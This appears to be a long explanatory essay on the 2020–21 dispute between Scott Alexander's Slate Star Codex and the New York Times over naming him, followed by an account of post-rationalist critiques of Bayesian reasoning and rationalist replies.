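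Metz gave his own account almost four years later. *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD's transcript from March 2024, quotes him as saying that the Times withholds a fact about an influential person only for a very good reason, such as real danger, and that staff had "countless discussions" about Alexander's case. ZMD, a rationalist who disliked the article, edited the transcript heavily for clarity, but Metz's remarks leave little doubt that the paper considered Alexander's request and rejected it. So Alexander was right about what the Times intended. His description of Metz as bound by a rule fits less well with Metz's account of colleagues discussing the particular case.

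### The deletion

Alexander told the Times that he would delete the blog unless the paper promised not to name him. He gave it very little warning because he feared that it would publish while he waited. He later apologised for the short notice, because it must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum and because people had convinced him that the paper couldn't have published so quickly.

He carried out the threat late on Monday 22 June, replacing the whole archive with a single post. Many accounts give the date as 23 June, which is the date on the post. He hoped that without a blog there would be no story, or that any story would have to discuss the paper's treatment of him. He kept a backup, so he could restore the blog if the Times gave way.

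In the post, Alexander asked readers to write politely to the paper's technology editor. He had assumed that she had staff to sort her mail, and apologised when he learned that hundreds or thousands of messages had gone to one person's inbox. The Verge's *Silicon Valley, Clubhouse, and the cult of VC victimhood* cites a source familiar with the Times's reporting, who put the total at thousands of emails and tweets and called some "toxic". Alexander had not named Metz, but the investor Balaji Srinivasan did on Twitter, where people then harassed Metz. Aaronson had also named him, and his name was already circulating on the blog's subreddit.

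### The petition and the argument inside the paper

Several rationalists wrote a petition, and the writers Sarah Haider and Tanner Greer, who had been organising their own, joined them. The petition asked the Times to respect Alexander's wish to keep his real name out of the planned article, but did not ask it to abandon the article.

More than 6,000 people signed in the first few days. Alexander put the total at 7,500 in January 2021, and Aaronson put it at 8,000 the following month in *A grand anticlimax*. The signatories included Steven Pinker, the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt, the philosopher Peter Singer and Paul Graham. Their support showed the Times how much influence the blog had, which Metz considered a reason to write about its author, but it wasn't evidence that Alexander had described the dispute accurately. Jackson thought most of the people defending Alexander trusted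 him because they knew him or his work, and advised everyone else to wait for more evidence than his word.

Some Times employees took Alexander's side. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times*, published on 24 June, quotes messages from an internal feedback channel with more than 2,000 members. Staff from the technology and product teams asked why the paper was "doxxing" a blogger. One of them had warned the customer care department to expect cancellations. Others replied that "doxxing" was the wrong word, because it normally means revealing someone's identity to encourage harassment.

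The quoted messages are good evidence that the argument took place, but most of the objections came from people with no say over articles, and nothing in the report shows that the debate about Alexander changed an editor's mind. The paper was also in a larger dispute at the time. Earlier that month its opinion editor had lost his job after publishing a senator's call to send troops against protesters, and employees had become quicker to criticise one another's work in the same channel.

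Alexander believed that hundreds of readers, perhaps thousands, had cancelled their subscriptions, but the Times gave no figure. He also repeated a story that customer service agents had begun asking people whether they were calling about "that blog thing".

### July: the New Yorker and The Verge

On 9 July, Gideon Lewis-Kraus published the first long account in a major magazine, "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media", in the New Yorker. He described the dispute as part of a wider quarrel between technology investors and the journalists who cover them. In his view, Srinivasan, Graham and others had made Alexander "a mascot and a martyr" in their struggle with the Times.

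Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, found the New Yorker article perceptive and reasonably fair, and noted that it left out Alexander's real name. *The Framers and the Framed*, by Greer of The Scholar's Stage, calls it probably the best neutral piece on the controversy. The praise comes mostly from Alexander's side, since Greer had helped organise the petition. Metz told ZMD that the New Yorker had not been fair to his point of view.

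A week later, The Verge reported a claim by one anonymous source that "not a word" of the Times article existed when Alexander deleted the blog. If that is true, neither Alexander's friends nor his enemies could have known how the article would turn out. But the claim doesn't contradict Alexander, because he had objected to the plan Metz described to him, and a reporter can plan to include a name long before he starts writing.

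In early July, Alexander told AllSides that he had heard nothing from the Times since the deletion (*When ‘Boundary Policing’ Becomes Intimidation*, 2020). On 21 July he added a note to his post, preserved in a forum thread called *RIP Slate Star Codex*, saying he was "cautiously optimistic" that the paper had changed its mind and that readers no longer needed to act. He also restored the old posts, accidentally sending about three hundred emails to each of five thousand people.

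### Leaving his job and returning under his own name

Alexander had lost his optimism by the time he posted an update two and a half months after the deletion. He reported that the Times had still told him nothing, although it had approached an acquaintance of his for another interview in August. People who had learned how much he valued his privacy were posting his surname all over Twitter. He had drawn attention to the name he wanted to hide, and he now thought that trying to stay anonymous was "a losing battle".

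Alexander and his employer agreed that he would leave gradually. He said the clinic did not force him out and was tentatively willing to keep him. But strangers were phoning to demand his dismissal, and he doubted that he could do psychotherapy well as a public figure. He got advice on his security and set up his own practice, Lorien Psychiatry, which aimed to treat uninsured patients for a quarter of the usual price. He was also negotiating with Substack, partly because he thought he would be safer with a company that promised to defend its writers.

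Scott Alexander opened Astral Codex Ten on 21 January 2021 and signed its first post "Scott Siskind". He wrote there that the Times had "decided not to publish the article" and that he therefore had only minor complaints left about the paper. The Times had never told him it had dropped the article. He had wrongly inferred this from seven months without one.

### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space" and the reply

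The Times published Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", on 13 February 2021. It included Alexander's surname, which he had already made public. According to The Verge's summary that day, the article presented Slate Star Codex as the centre of a community that thought AI might eventually destroy the world. It also described investors and start-up leaders who read the blog and believed it was up to them to build AI safely, and reported that many in these circles deeply distrusted the press.

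Alexander answered the same weekend in *Statement on New York Times Article*. He disputed the Times article's treatment of his views on race, feminism and women in technology, and its attempt to link him to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. More seriously, he accused the paper of misrepresenting him in retaliation for his public protest. He wrote that people "in the know" had warned him to expect this as soon as the Times had an excuse.

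Alexander named none of these people and produced no document. His other evidence was a change in Metz's interviews. He had heard that Metz first spoke mostly to people who liked the blog, and that after the deletion the Times turned to people who hated Alexander and asked leading questions. But in a January post he had offered innocent explanations for the change: the paper might have wondered what he was hiding, or Metz might have been saving the hostile interviews for last. The post also said that nobody at the Times seemed to have borne him ill will, at least at first. In February he called the negative article predictable.

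The accusation could still be true, since editors who wanted revenge would be unlikely to admit it. But it is Alexander's interpretation, and even some writers who disliked the article didn't accept it. Matthew Yglesias called the article terrible in his newsletter, Slow Boring, but thought Alexander's explanation was too conspiratorial.

Alexander asked his readers not to cause trouble for Metz, whom he suspected the paper had pressured into writing the piece. Metz gave no hint of pressure when he spoke to ZMD in 2024. He said he had tried very hard to describe the blog and its community accurately, and felt he had succeeded.

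## Was the Times right to name Scott Alexander, and was its portrait fair?

The Times had good reason to write about Alexander but little reason to print his surname, and parts of its article were misleading. These judgements are independent, since a paper can plan to name someone it shouldn't and still describe him accurately. In The Scholar's Stage, Greer counted seven questions that people were treating as one, from whether the Times should have named Alexander to whether Silicon Valley should replace East Coast institutions. He thought Balaji Srinivasan, who wanted them replaced, had an interest in making the naming of one blogger settle that last question.

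### Whether to print the name

Metz gave the paper's reasoning to ZMD in their 2024 interview. It amounts to this:

1. Alexander was influential, so he was worth writing about.
2. A newspaper should print the relevant facts about such people unless it has a very good reason not to.
3. His surname was a relevant fact, and an obvious one.
4. A psychiatrist's wish to keep his distance from patients is not a reason of that kind. Alexander had chosen to be a popular blogger as well, so the ethics of his profession were "his issue, not mine".

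When ZMD asked Metz in an interview about the public interest in revealing Alexander's surname, Metz described how influential Alexander was. Influence is a good reason for an article, but it doesn't explain what readers would gain from the surname. A surname matters if it connects a writer to something readers should know about, such as a hidden employer or a criminal record. "Siskind" connected Alexander to a job treating patients. One reader of the interview, used to British newspapers, argued that they always give full names and that a reporter looks foolish keeping a secret readers can uncover in five minutes. Another replied that a journalist can easily discuss Charlie Sheen's effect on the film industry without mentioning that his legal name is Carlos Estévez.

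Alexander was mainly worried about people searching his surname and finding the blog, so the ease of finding his name from the blog is a weaker argument for printing it than it seems. A Times article containing both would have come up whenever anyone searched for the doctor. *The New York Times vs. Slate Star Codex* (Sokka shot first, 2021) quotes his deletion notice, in which he conceded that he hadn't always protected the name well but thought he had done better than letting the Times print it. If the name was obvious, curious readers could have looked it up themselves, so the paper would have lost little by leaving it out.

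The strongest argument against naming him concerned his patients. Greer compared the problem to what therapists call a dual relationship, in which a client also knows the therapist in some other role. A psychiatrist can't easily treat somebody who already adores or hates him as a writer. A commenter under the interview replied reasonably that patients can't judge the quality of therapy very well and may have a right to know what their therapist believes, giving the example of a psychiatrist who secretly led a Ku Klux Klan chapter. That example supports exposing a particular fact about a doctor, but in June 2020 Alexander understood that the Times was planning a friendly article. Greer doubted that Alexander could have kept his two roles apart forever, but thought he should be the one to choose between them.

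Most of the disagreement is about who has to justify themselves. Metz thought a newspaper prints a name unless the subject can show danger. In his return post, Alexander argued that a newspaper should leave out a pseudonymous writer's name unless it can show a compelling public interest. The writer Will Wilkinson, who defended the Times, replied that using real names makes people answer for what they write, and that a right to pseudonymity would require punishing anyone who revealed a name. His reply is a good objection to a legal right to pseudonymity, but not to a newspaper choosing to withhold a name.

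In Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, Robby Soave wrote that the Times had recently granted requests to withhold a name in roughly similar cases, though he didn't identify one there. Alexander believed that the paper made exceptions for a few sympathetic groups, such as sex workers. If either is right, the Times needed to explain why his reasons for anonymity were weaker than the ones it had accepted.

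Printing the name in 2020 would therefore have given readers very little information and done real harm to Alexander and some of his patients. It would not have put him in mortal danger, as he later admitted, though some of his supporters thought it would. The Times never exposed him, because he published the name himself first.

### The claim about Silicon Valley

Metz called the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche" and listed important people who read it, including Altman, Graham and Patrick Collison, head of the payments company Stripe. In Slow Boring, Yglesias reduced the article to a faulty syllogism: powerful people in technology read Alexander, Alexander has written things about race and gender that progressives dislike, so Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. The conclusion doesn't follow, because people often read writers they disagree with. Yglesias added that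 Alexander's readers included the columnists Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein, and that David Brooks had quoted him in the Times.

The economics writer Noah Smith tried to measure the blog's reach in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists* (2021). About 8,000 people had answered Alexander's 2020 reader survey, and the San Francisco Bay Area had about 387,000 technology workers. Smith generously assumed four times as many regular readers as survey responses:

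4 × 8,000 ÷ 387,000 ≈ 8.3%

This counts every reader as a Bay Area technology worker, but only about 40% of those surveyed worked with computers. Counting only that 40% lowers the share to about 3.3%, even if all of them lived in the Bay Area. Smith also noted that 92% of the internet industry's political donations in 2020 went to Democrats.

The figures make it very unlikely that the blog turned the industry to the right. They are less useful for judging the blog's influence, since one reader who runs OpenAI may matter more than a thousand programmers. The technology journalist Eric Newcomer agreed with much of what Smith and Yglesias wrote, but didn't think it contradicted the Times. In *Weekend reading*, he argued that investors such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel had great power and seldom explained their political philosophy, so reporters looked for clues in what such people read.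 He admitted that this could seem "a little specious". Metz had good evidence that powerful people read Alexander, but his critics were right to ask what those readers had done differently as a result.

### Extremists, omissions and a mistake

The dispute was over how much the far-right commenters on Alexander's blog mattered. Metz quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, on the unusually wide range of opinion under Alexander's posts, then added that the voices included white supremacists and neo-fascists. Smith thought the article was unfair, but he also believed Alexander should have banned the Nazis among his commenters long before.

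Kelsey Piper, a rationalist and a journalist at Vox, had told Metz that he could test whether the blog was a "gateway" to right-wing extremism by looking at its reader surveys, surveys of other groups or traffic to right-wing sites. In the article, Metz wrote that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right" and thought that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair. Piper told ZMD that she had actually objected to reporting that sets one opinion beside another without finding out which is true. Metz answered that he had checked everything with her before publication, and that she complained only afterwards.

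Aaronson thought the article's underlying thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He had told Metz that it could also lead people away from extremism, and that Alexander had persuaded some readers not to vote for Trump, but the article left this out. Without the kind of data Piper suggested, though, both accounts of rationalism's influence rest on anecdotes.

Aaronson listed fourteen complaints about the article. The most serious was that it never mentioned how early many rationalists had been right about Covid, although Metz had told Aaronson in June 2020 that this was partly why he wanted to write it. Metz's remark supports Alexander's account of the original pitch. Greer blamed the article's faults on a reporter with little time fitting an unfamiliar group into a familiar story. But Aaronson had spent many hours talking to Metz and says he raised all fourteen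 points, so Metz or his editors knew what they were leaving out.

Aaronson objected, among other things, to the article's claim that DeepMind's founders feared AI could turn against humanity and therefore felt they were among the few people prepared to build it safely. He thought this made a reasonable concern sound sinister, and would have described them as advocates for safety amid a mad rush to invest. Metz's version has aged better, since several people who feared AI went on to run the companies now competing to build it.

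The article contained at least one false statement, although Aaronson also wrote that it contained none, only insinuations. Metz compared one of Alexander's posts with a memo by James Damore, whom Google fired in 2017, and wrote that Damore had blamed the shortage of women in technical jobs on "biological differences, not anything else". As Reason pointed out, Damore had written that biology "may in part explain" it. The mistake made Alexander as well as Damore look more extreme, because Metz had presented their views as similar. Alexander said in his statement that he believed women lose interest in computing by high school, and that his research suggested no average difference in ability between men and women.

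### The Charles Murray passage

The most disputed lines concern Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a 1994 book about intelligence and class. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and Metz identified Murray as someone who had proposed a link between race and IQ. In the next sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had noted in another post Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

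Alexander had aligned himself with Murray on poverty in May 2016, in "Three Great Articles On Poverty, And Why I Disagree With All Of Them". Assistant Village Idiot (2016), a blogger who shared his position, copied out the relevant paragraph that month, and it matches the text Alexander quoted in his defence five years later. In that paragraph, Alexander doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to write software. He named Murray as the only public figure he could think of who shared his outlook, and said they both favoured a guaranteed basic income. His follow-up, Slate Star Codex's *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree With Each Other* (2016), starts with a study of whether winning the lottery made Swedes healthier or better educated.

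Alexander called the passage "a weirdly brazen type of falsehood" and said he had only agreed with Murray on an unrelated matter. This is nearly right, but the paragraph in which he agreed with Murray does touch on genetics. He wrote that neither he nor Murray would "dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which implies that they would attribute some to it. Aaronson described the position as "hereditarian leftism". But thinking that heredity helps explain why some individuals are poor doesn't commit anyone to a belief about racial differences.

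When ZMD called the passage guilt by association, Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing all their views. Then he said, "It's also true that what I wrote was true." He added that the rationalists, including Alexander, often discussed race and IQ. Metz said he had done a lot of reporting that didn't appear in the article, and he described people "dancing around those areas" in print and elsewhere.

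Both sentences in the article are literally true, but together they would make most readers think that Alexander had sided with Murray about race. It is like writing that a politician aligned himself with Henry Ford, who published antisemitic tracts, when the politician had praised Ford for paying high wages. Metz's defence amounts to saying that the impression was correct, even though this post didn't support it. If the impression was correct, he should have cited something that supported it.

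Yglesias also found the choice of evidence odd, since he thought Alexander had written things about race that were truly controversial and easy to find. His example came from a post urging people to give 10% of their income to charity. In it, Alexander imagined that a Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter with five million participants completely stopped the police from harming unarmed Black people, saving 100 lives a year for 20 years. That is 2,000 lives, or one for every 2,500 participants. By Alexander's figures, each participant could have done as much good by giving a dollar to a malaria charity. Many people would find the comparison offensive, but it is an argument about how to save the most lives, so it wouldn't have supported Metz's implication either.

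### Neoreaction, in public and in private

The article also connected Alexander with neoreaction, partly on the evidence that he had once linked to the blog of Nick Land, a British philosopher who became a neoreactionary. Aaronson and Soave replied that Land was then known mainly for his writing on AI.

Alexander's best public defence was *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013), a rebuttal of about 30,000 words posted on Slate Star Codex. It takes on two bloggers who claimed that modern society was in severe decline, Curtis Yarvin (writing as Mencius Moldbug) and Michael Anissimov. Alexander reasoned that if progressive politics had been ruining the West since the French Revolution, the damage should appear over many decades and in most Western countries, not just in one bad decade in America.

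He then checked Anissimov's evidence. Total crime figures are misleading because a larger police force records more offences, and Parliament can change what counts as a crime. Murder figures are more reliable. The homicide rate was generally about 1.5 per 100,000 people in Victorian England and 1.2 in modern Britain. American suicides had fallen by about 20% between 1960 and 2002. Reported happiness had risen in 19 of 26 countries with long records.

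Isegoria's *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ* (2013) quotes the neoreactionary blogger Foseti, who objected that he had never seen any reactionary argue that everything was getting worse. In March 2014 Alexander added a note accepting that he had treated Anissimov's opinions as the whole movement's, and that his section on decline was weaker than it should be. Alexander's FAQ is still strong evidence that he rejected neoreactionary politics, but not that he rejected all the movement's factual claims. He had earlier written a summary of its ideas that he worried was too persuasive.

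Soon after the Times article appeared, Topher Brennan, an acquaintance of Alexander's, posted screenshots of a private email dated 20 February 2014. Brennan later deleted them but told Newcomer they were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment, and he doesn't seem to have denied writing it.

segyges, in *The Scott Alexander Email*, reproduces the text with a hostile commentary. The email lists reasons for thinking that neoreactionaries were worth reading. The first is that "HBD" was "probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". HBD stands for "human biodiversity", an online label for the idea that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, which many people regard as racism under a new name. The email links to a blog post arguing that the gap in test scores between Black and white Americans is largely genetic. It also complains that accusations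 of racism were holding back groups such as rationalists and computer scientists. The writer asks Brennan never to tell anyone, and says that otherwise he would probably leave the internet or "seek some sort of horrible revenge".

According to segyges, the email can only mean that many nonwhite people are genetically inferior. That reading is harsher than the email itself, in which the writer hedges the claim and doesn't comment on anyone's worth. Some of the commentary is guesswork, such as the suggestion that a link about bad modern poetry was a complaint about Black students. But the link about test scores makes it hard to deny that race and intelligence were part of what the writer meant. Segyges also noticed that the writer contradicts the FAQ by crediting Anissimov with revealing that crime had risen tenfold in a century. The FAQ already included an explanation of why such figures are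 unreliable.

If the email is authentic, Metz was right that Alexander was guarded in public about his views on race, and some of Alexander's defenders were too quick to call any such suggestion a smear. But the email doesn't make the Murray passage fair, because the post Metz cited was about poverty. A private message from 2014 also can't establish what Alexander believed when the article came out.

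Wilkinson thought the article's choice of material had an innocent explanation. A reporter who saw a man delete seven years of work to protect his surname would naturally wonder what he was hiding. Patients or employers might object to the posts about feminism, Murray and neoreaction, so those were the obvious place to look. Wilkinson admitted he was speculating, but his explanation needs fewer assumptions than Alexander's theory that the article was revenge. It explains why Metz wrote about those subjects, though not why he worded the Murray passage as he did.

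The wider connection between rationalists and neoreaction is also disputed. *Reliable Sources*, a post on the EA Forum, attributes the perceived link largely to one determined critic, who put great weight on a single sentence in a TechCrunch article. A reader who admired the post still thought it understated the link. A LessWrong member had once described how such a reputation can reinforce itself when people hear that the site is full of neoreactionaries, go there to discuss neoreaction, and so give the next visitor the same impression.

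### The press and the rationalists afterwards

Many rationalists concluded that they shouldn't talk to reporters. On the day the article appeared, Aaronson wrote that he would keep talking to them, even to Metz. His commenters argued with him, and in a follow-up two days later Aaronson (2021) reconsidered. By 2024 people were warning ZMD against talking to Metz, but ZMD thought that people who believe in free speech should take the risk. Metz found the complaints about his article ironic, since some of the people who thought he should have avoided race also believed that nothing should be off limits. Refusing interviews may also make coverage worse, because the reporter will then hear mostly from critics.

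The dispute also embarrassed people who had objected to doxing, because Metz wrote that readers of the blog had posted his address and phone number on Twitter. A commenter on another EA Forum post, *Slate Star Codex, EA, and self-reflection*, defended the protests as mostly polite and said the evidence of attacks on Metz's editor consisted of five tweets by obscure users. Most supporters probably did behave well, but that did little to help Metz.

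Srinivasan's position was more awkward, because he had been one of Alexander's loudest supporters. The Times article quoted a 2013 email from him about journalists who had criticized Silicon Valley's neoreactionaries. Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far-right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) describes the email as a proposal that neoreactionaries dox and harass individual reporters. The site considered this important news and complained that the Times had been vague about the context. Alexander had already joked in his return post that Srinivasan's suggestions for dealing with journalists weren't usable "while the Geneva Convention remains in effect".

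Metz kept following the rationalists and their arguments about AI. He met ZMD in February 2024 at a protest by Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems. He was still convinced that Alexander was worth covering, and pointed out that Slate Star Codex had come up in OpenAI's response to a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

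## What do post-rationalists hold, and how do rationalists answer them?

Post-rationalists like the rationalists but are among their most persistent critics. They think formal reasoning becomes useful only after somebody has decided which features of a situation matter, and that no formula can make this decision. They also think practical skill, custom and ritual contain a great deal of knowledge that nobody could set out as an argument. Most rationalists accept modest versions of these claims and say they knew them already. They reject bolder versions, such as the claim that thought has no general laws or that a useful belief needn't be true.

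Post-rationalists have never agreed on a doctrine. Eigenrobot's syllabus is mainly a reading list. In December 2020 Yudkowsky joked on Twitter about people who complain that a critic has missed the post-rationalist thesis, asking "WHAT thesis". *Why I'm Not A Postrat* (2021), an unfinished essay apparently by the writer John David Pressman, quotes the joke and then tries to identify the thesis. David Chapman, a former AI researcher influenced by Buddhism, comes closest to setting out a system on his website Meaningness. Much of the rest of post-rationalist thought comes from Ribbonfarm, a blog that the consultant Venkatesh Rao started in 2007 and for which Sarah Perry also wrote.

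### Chapman's argument about probability

In 2013 Chapman began complaining about "pop Bayesianism", his name for the enthusiasm for Bayes' theorem on LessWrong. He had no quarrel with the mathematics. In *Thinking about thinking*, a post from that year, he calls probability a solved problem and only a small part of thinking well. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. To apply Bayes' theorem, a person needs a list of hypotheses and some idea of what counts as evidence. The theorem supplies neither.
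2. She can't list every hypothesis. If she wants to know what causes manic depression, each grain of sand in the universe is a logically possible cause. She ignores the sand without even considering it, because she already understands roughly how the world works.
3. She also needs suitable categories. "Sadness" is probably too broad, since it covers several different things, while a record of the voltage in every neuron contains far too much detail.
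4. Once she has good hypotheses and categories, the rest is arithmetic. Most of the thinking came earlier.

Chapman adds that a way of framing a problem can be more or less useful but never true or false, because every framing leaves something out. *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, a LessWrong essay, uses his best-known illustration. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but the water is in the cells of an eggplant. Nobody can sensibly put a probability on "there is water in the refrigerator" without knowing whether the person asking wants water to drink.

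Even a very precise probability depends on which possibilities somebody considered. In *The probability of green cheese*, Chapman imagines an astronomer whose software reports a probability of 0.9837 that a small crater on the moon consists of green cheese. The astronomer doesn't believe it, and thinks of several possibilities that the software's calculation left out. A cleaner may have dropped a sandwich crumb on the lens, or his colleagues may be playing a prank, since it is April Fools' Day. Then he remembers that a Chinese space official promised a "special surprise", and the cheese starts to seem possible again.

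Chapman calls the missing skill meta-rationality. It means judging whether a formal method suits a situation, how to set the problem up, and when to abandon the setup. *Meta-rational practices* (Chapman, 2024) gives the example of an epidemiologist whose model of a new disease leaves out growing religious opposition to the countermeasures. She can't put a number on the opposition, but a forecast without it may be badly wrong. She might keep the model as a rough guide but stop using it for exact predictions.

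Others had noticed the problem long before Chapman, whose contribution was to press it on people who had made Bayes' theorem part of their identity. Chapman credits Leonard Savage, a founder of Bayesian statistics, with the term "small world" for a simplified list of possibilities. Savage thought that no complete set of rules could tell people how to choose one. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) found economists, philosophers and management theorists discussing similar ideas under names that include "unawareness", "unforeseen contingencies" and "Knightian uncertainty".

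### A worked example

Suppose a woman wants to know whether the bakery she is planning will still be open in five years. The figures here are invented. She starts from the survival rate of small businesses, which she takes to be 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. Then she runs a market stall for a month and sells out every Saturday. She thinks 60% of bakeries that survive would have sold out like this, against 20% of those that fail, so selling out is three times as likely if her bakery will survive. Her odds of survival become 3 to 1, or a 75% chance.

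Bayes' theorem did that last step perfectly. But "small businesses in general" was her choice, and she could have compared herself with other groups:

| Comparison group | Chance before the stall | Chance after the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Food businesses run by first-time owners | 30% | 56% |
| All small businesses | 50% | 75% |
| Bakeries run by trained bakers | 70% | 88% |

She may belong to all three groups. Her evidence was the same each time, and the answer moved by 32 percentage points.

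Now suppose a friend points out that the town is crowded on Saturdays and empty for the rest of the week. She had been imagining failure as a lack of interest in her bread. She now decides that half of all failures would come from having customers only on Saturdays, and that bakeries of this kind would sell out in a trial 60% of the time, just like the ones that survive. The chance of selling out, if the bakery is going to fail, is now:

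(0.5 × 0.2) + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.4

The evidence is then only 1.5 times as likely if the bakery will survive as if it will fail, and her estimate falls from 75% to 60%. It falls because she has thought of another way to fail, even though she has no new sales figures. A supermarket might also open next door, or she might hate getting up at three in the morning, but the calculation includes these only if she thinks of them or leaves room for "something else".

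A rationalist can accept all of this and still like the arithmetic. The baker could give each comparison group a weight and average the results. Once her friend had mentioned Saturdays, she used the theorem to work out how far to lower her estimate, which she would probably have got wrong by feel. The philosopher de Canson argues that people come to consider new possibilities by refining ones they already had. The baker's case fits, since she divided "failure", which was already on her list, into two kinds.

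Theorists also have an answer, in principle, to where hypotheses come from. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating every possible computer program as a hypothesis about the data and giving shorter programs more weight. In the simplest version, a program that is L bits long gets a starting weight of 2^(−L), so ten extra bits make a hypothesis about a thousand times less likely at the outset. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so it doesn't help the baker. But it does show that choosing hypotheses isn't beyond all mathematical description, though post-rationalists sometimes imply that it is.

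The same problem affects step-by-step estimates of AI risk, which depend on the list of steps being complete. Alexander's extra 30% for disasters other than extinction works like the baker's "something else". Chapman's argument gives no reason to think such estimates are too high, because people can overlook ways for things to go right as easily as ways for them to go wrong.

### Alexander's answer in 2013

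Scott Alexander replied to Chapman's first complaints in *On first looking into Chapman's "Pop Bayesianism"*, a Slate Star Codex post he wrote before Chapman had written out the argument about hypotheses. He defends Bayesianism by comparing it with two other attitudes to knowledge. "Aristotelians" think that a claim is true or false and that they can usually prove which. Followers of the writer Robert Anton Wilson notice that people who felt certain have often been wrong, and conclude that it is best to believe nothing. A Bayesian holds beliefs with varying confidence and changes them when evidence comes in.

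Chapman doubted that anybody thinks in black and white, so Alexander gave examples. As a medical student, he had discussed whether a man whose remarks sounded vaguely suicidal should be committed to a psychiatric hospital against his will. Another student argued that if there was any chance the man would shoot himself, it would be irresponsible to let him go. Alexander pointed out that there was some chance the other student would shoot himself too. The student laughed, and it took a senior psychiatrist to explain the basics of probability. Alexander concluded that people handle uncertainty well in familiar situations and badly in unfamiliar ones, which include most of politics, religion and philosophy.

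Chapman answered in the comments that Bayesianism now seemed to mean "don't be an idiot". He was in favour of that, but he didn't see why Bayes should get the credit. Vaniver, later a LessWrong moderator, defined a Bayesian more exactly, as someone who treats uncertainty as a fact about her own mind, expresses it in numbers, and acts on the expected value of the results. Chapman asked how often Vaniver really did this, and said he himself did so only very occasionally.

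Alexander's hospital story is good evidence that thinking in degrees is valuable and that educated people sometimes fail to do it. It is weaker evidence for Bayes' theorem, which nobody in the story used. His post also doesn't address Chapman's best argument, which came later. The baker already knew what Alexander's medical student needed to hear, that some risks are larger than others, but needed somebody to mention Saturdays.

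### Knowledge that people can't write down

Chapman's doubts about explicit reasoning go back to his work on robots. As a student he studied how a robot could plan a sequence of actions to achieve several goals at once, such as stacking coloured blocks in the right order. He found a method that always worked. He also proved that no method could be efficient in every case, even though people manage everyday tasks without much trouble.

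Chapman and another researcher, Phil Agre, spent a couple of years watching people do ordinary things. They took one idea from a cookbook, which told readers that "it's right in front of you". A cook making scrambled eggs looks into the pan to see what to do next, rather than planning every movement. Chapman and Agre wrote programs that similarly looked for information when they needed it. These programs could handle complicated and unpredictable settings, although they contained no probabilities.

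Chapman's programs show that competent action doesn't require explicit probabilities. Some Bayesians reply that people must be doing the calculations unconsciously, which Chapman compares to using God to explain whatever science can't. He has a point when there is no separate evidence for those calculations. But he doesn't show that explicit reasoning is useless. A cook may want to know why eggs set at a certain temperature, especially when the usual method stops working.

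On Ribbonfarm, Rao applied a similar idea to politics. His 2010 essay "A Big Little Idea Called Legibility" introduced many readers to *Seeing Like a State*, a book by the political scientist James C. Scott. In Scott's account, officials look at something complicated, such as a village where everyone grows many crops on small, awkward plots, and assume it makes no sense because they can't understand it. They replace it with something orderly that they can measure and tax, such as a huge collective farm. Yields fall and people starve, because the old plots were based on knowledge of soil and weather that the farmers could use but had never written down.

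Rationalists know these examples well, partly because Alexander reviewed Scott's book at length. *Why I'm Not A Postrat* accepts the story about villages but objects to the moral that general principles are a tool of the powerful. It argues that general principles let an outsider catch an expert's mistake, and that if all knowledge were local, ordinary people would be at the mercy of specialists. Someone who suspected that a health official was wrong would have to study the field for as many years as the official had.

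The essay uses computing to show how much a general rule can do. Take every possible string of sixteen ones and zeros, and ask whether each contains an odd number of ones. There are 65,536 strings. Each takes two bytes to write down, and its answer takes one bit, so a table of all the answers needs:

65,536 × (2 + ⅛) = 139,264 bytes

A short program that computes the answers takes 430 bytes, less than 1/300 the size of the table, and needs hardly any changes to handle longer strings. The essay argues that physics resembles the program more than the table, since a few equations cover an enormous number of cases. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that all knowledge is local. It doesn't show that knowledge of farming can be condensed nearly as much, because a village's soil and weather don't follow from a simple definition, and the planners failed by assuming that they did.

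### Ritual, emotion and myth

Post-rationalists also think a community needs more than argument. Two people may agree on every reason to trust each other and still not do so. Singing or eating together every week might build more trust, and people don't have to accept a theory of why it works. In "Ritual and the Consciousness Monoculture", a 2015 Ribbonfarm essay, Perry argued that group rituals produce states of mind that modern people seldom reach, and that a society without them loses a kind of mental variety. Some post-rationalists similarly think that a religion that has lasted for centuries may contain good advice about how to live, even if the events in its myths never happened.

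Rationalists accept that ritual works, and since 2011 many of them have celebrated a winter Solstice with songs and speeches about the dangers and hopes of the future. But they wanted a ritual that didn't require anybody to believe something false, and on this point they disagree with some post-rationalists. The evolutionary case for religion is also weaker than it sounds, because a belief can spread by making people have more children or punish unbelievers, whether or not it makes them happier.

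*Why I'm Not A Postrat* quotes a bolder argument from the writer Sonya Mann. She accepts that true beliefs are useful when people act on them and would suffer for being wrong. In all other cases, she argues, it is rational to believe whatever is most advantageous, including what is fashionable. A person who sorts her beliefs perfectly this way should do better than one who always insists on the facts.

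Much depends on the word "perfectly", because a person sorting her beliefs would have to know in advance which ones she will someday act on. The essay gives a firsthand account of adults who, during the housing crash of 2008, refused to admit problems that were hurting them and the people around them. Each belief had presumably been comfortable until it began to do harm. Mann's argument is more convincing as a description of how people behave, particularly where they can lose a job for telling the truth.

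### Kegan's stages

Chapman explains the whole dispute with the Harvard psychologist Robert Kegan's theory of how adults mature, which Chapman summarized in *Developing ethical, social, and cognitive competence* (2015). In Kegan's theory, each stage lets people stand back from something that used to define them.

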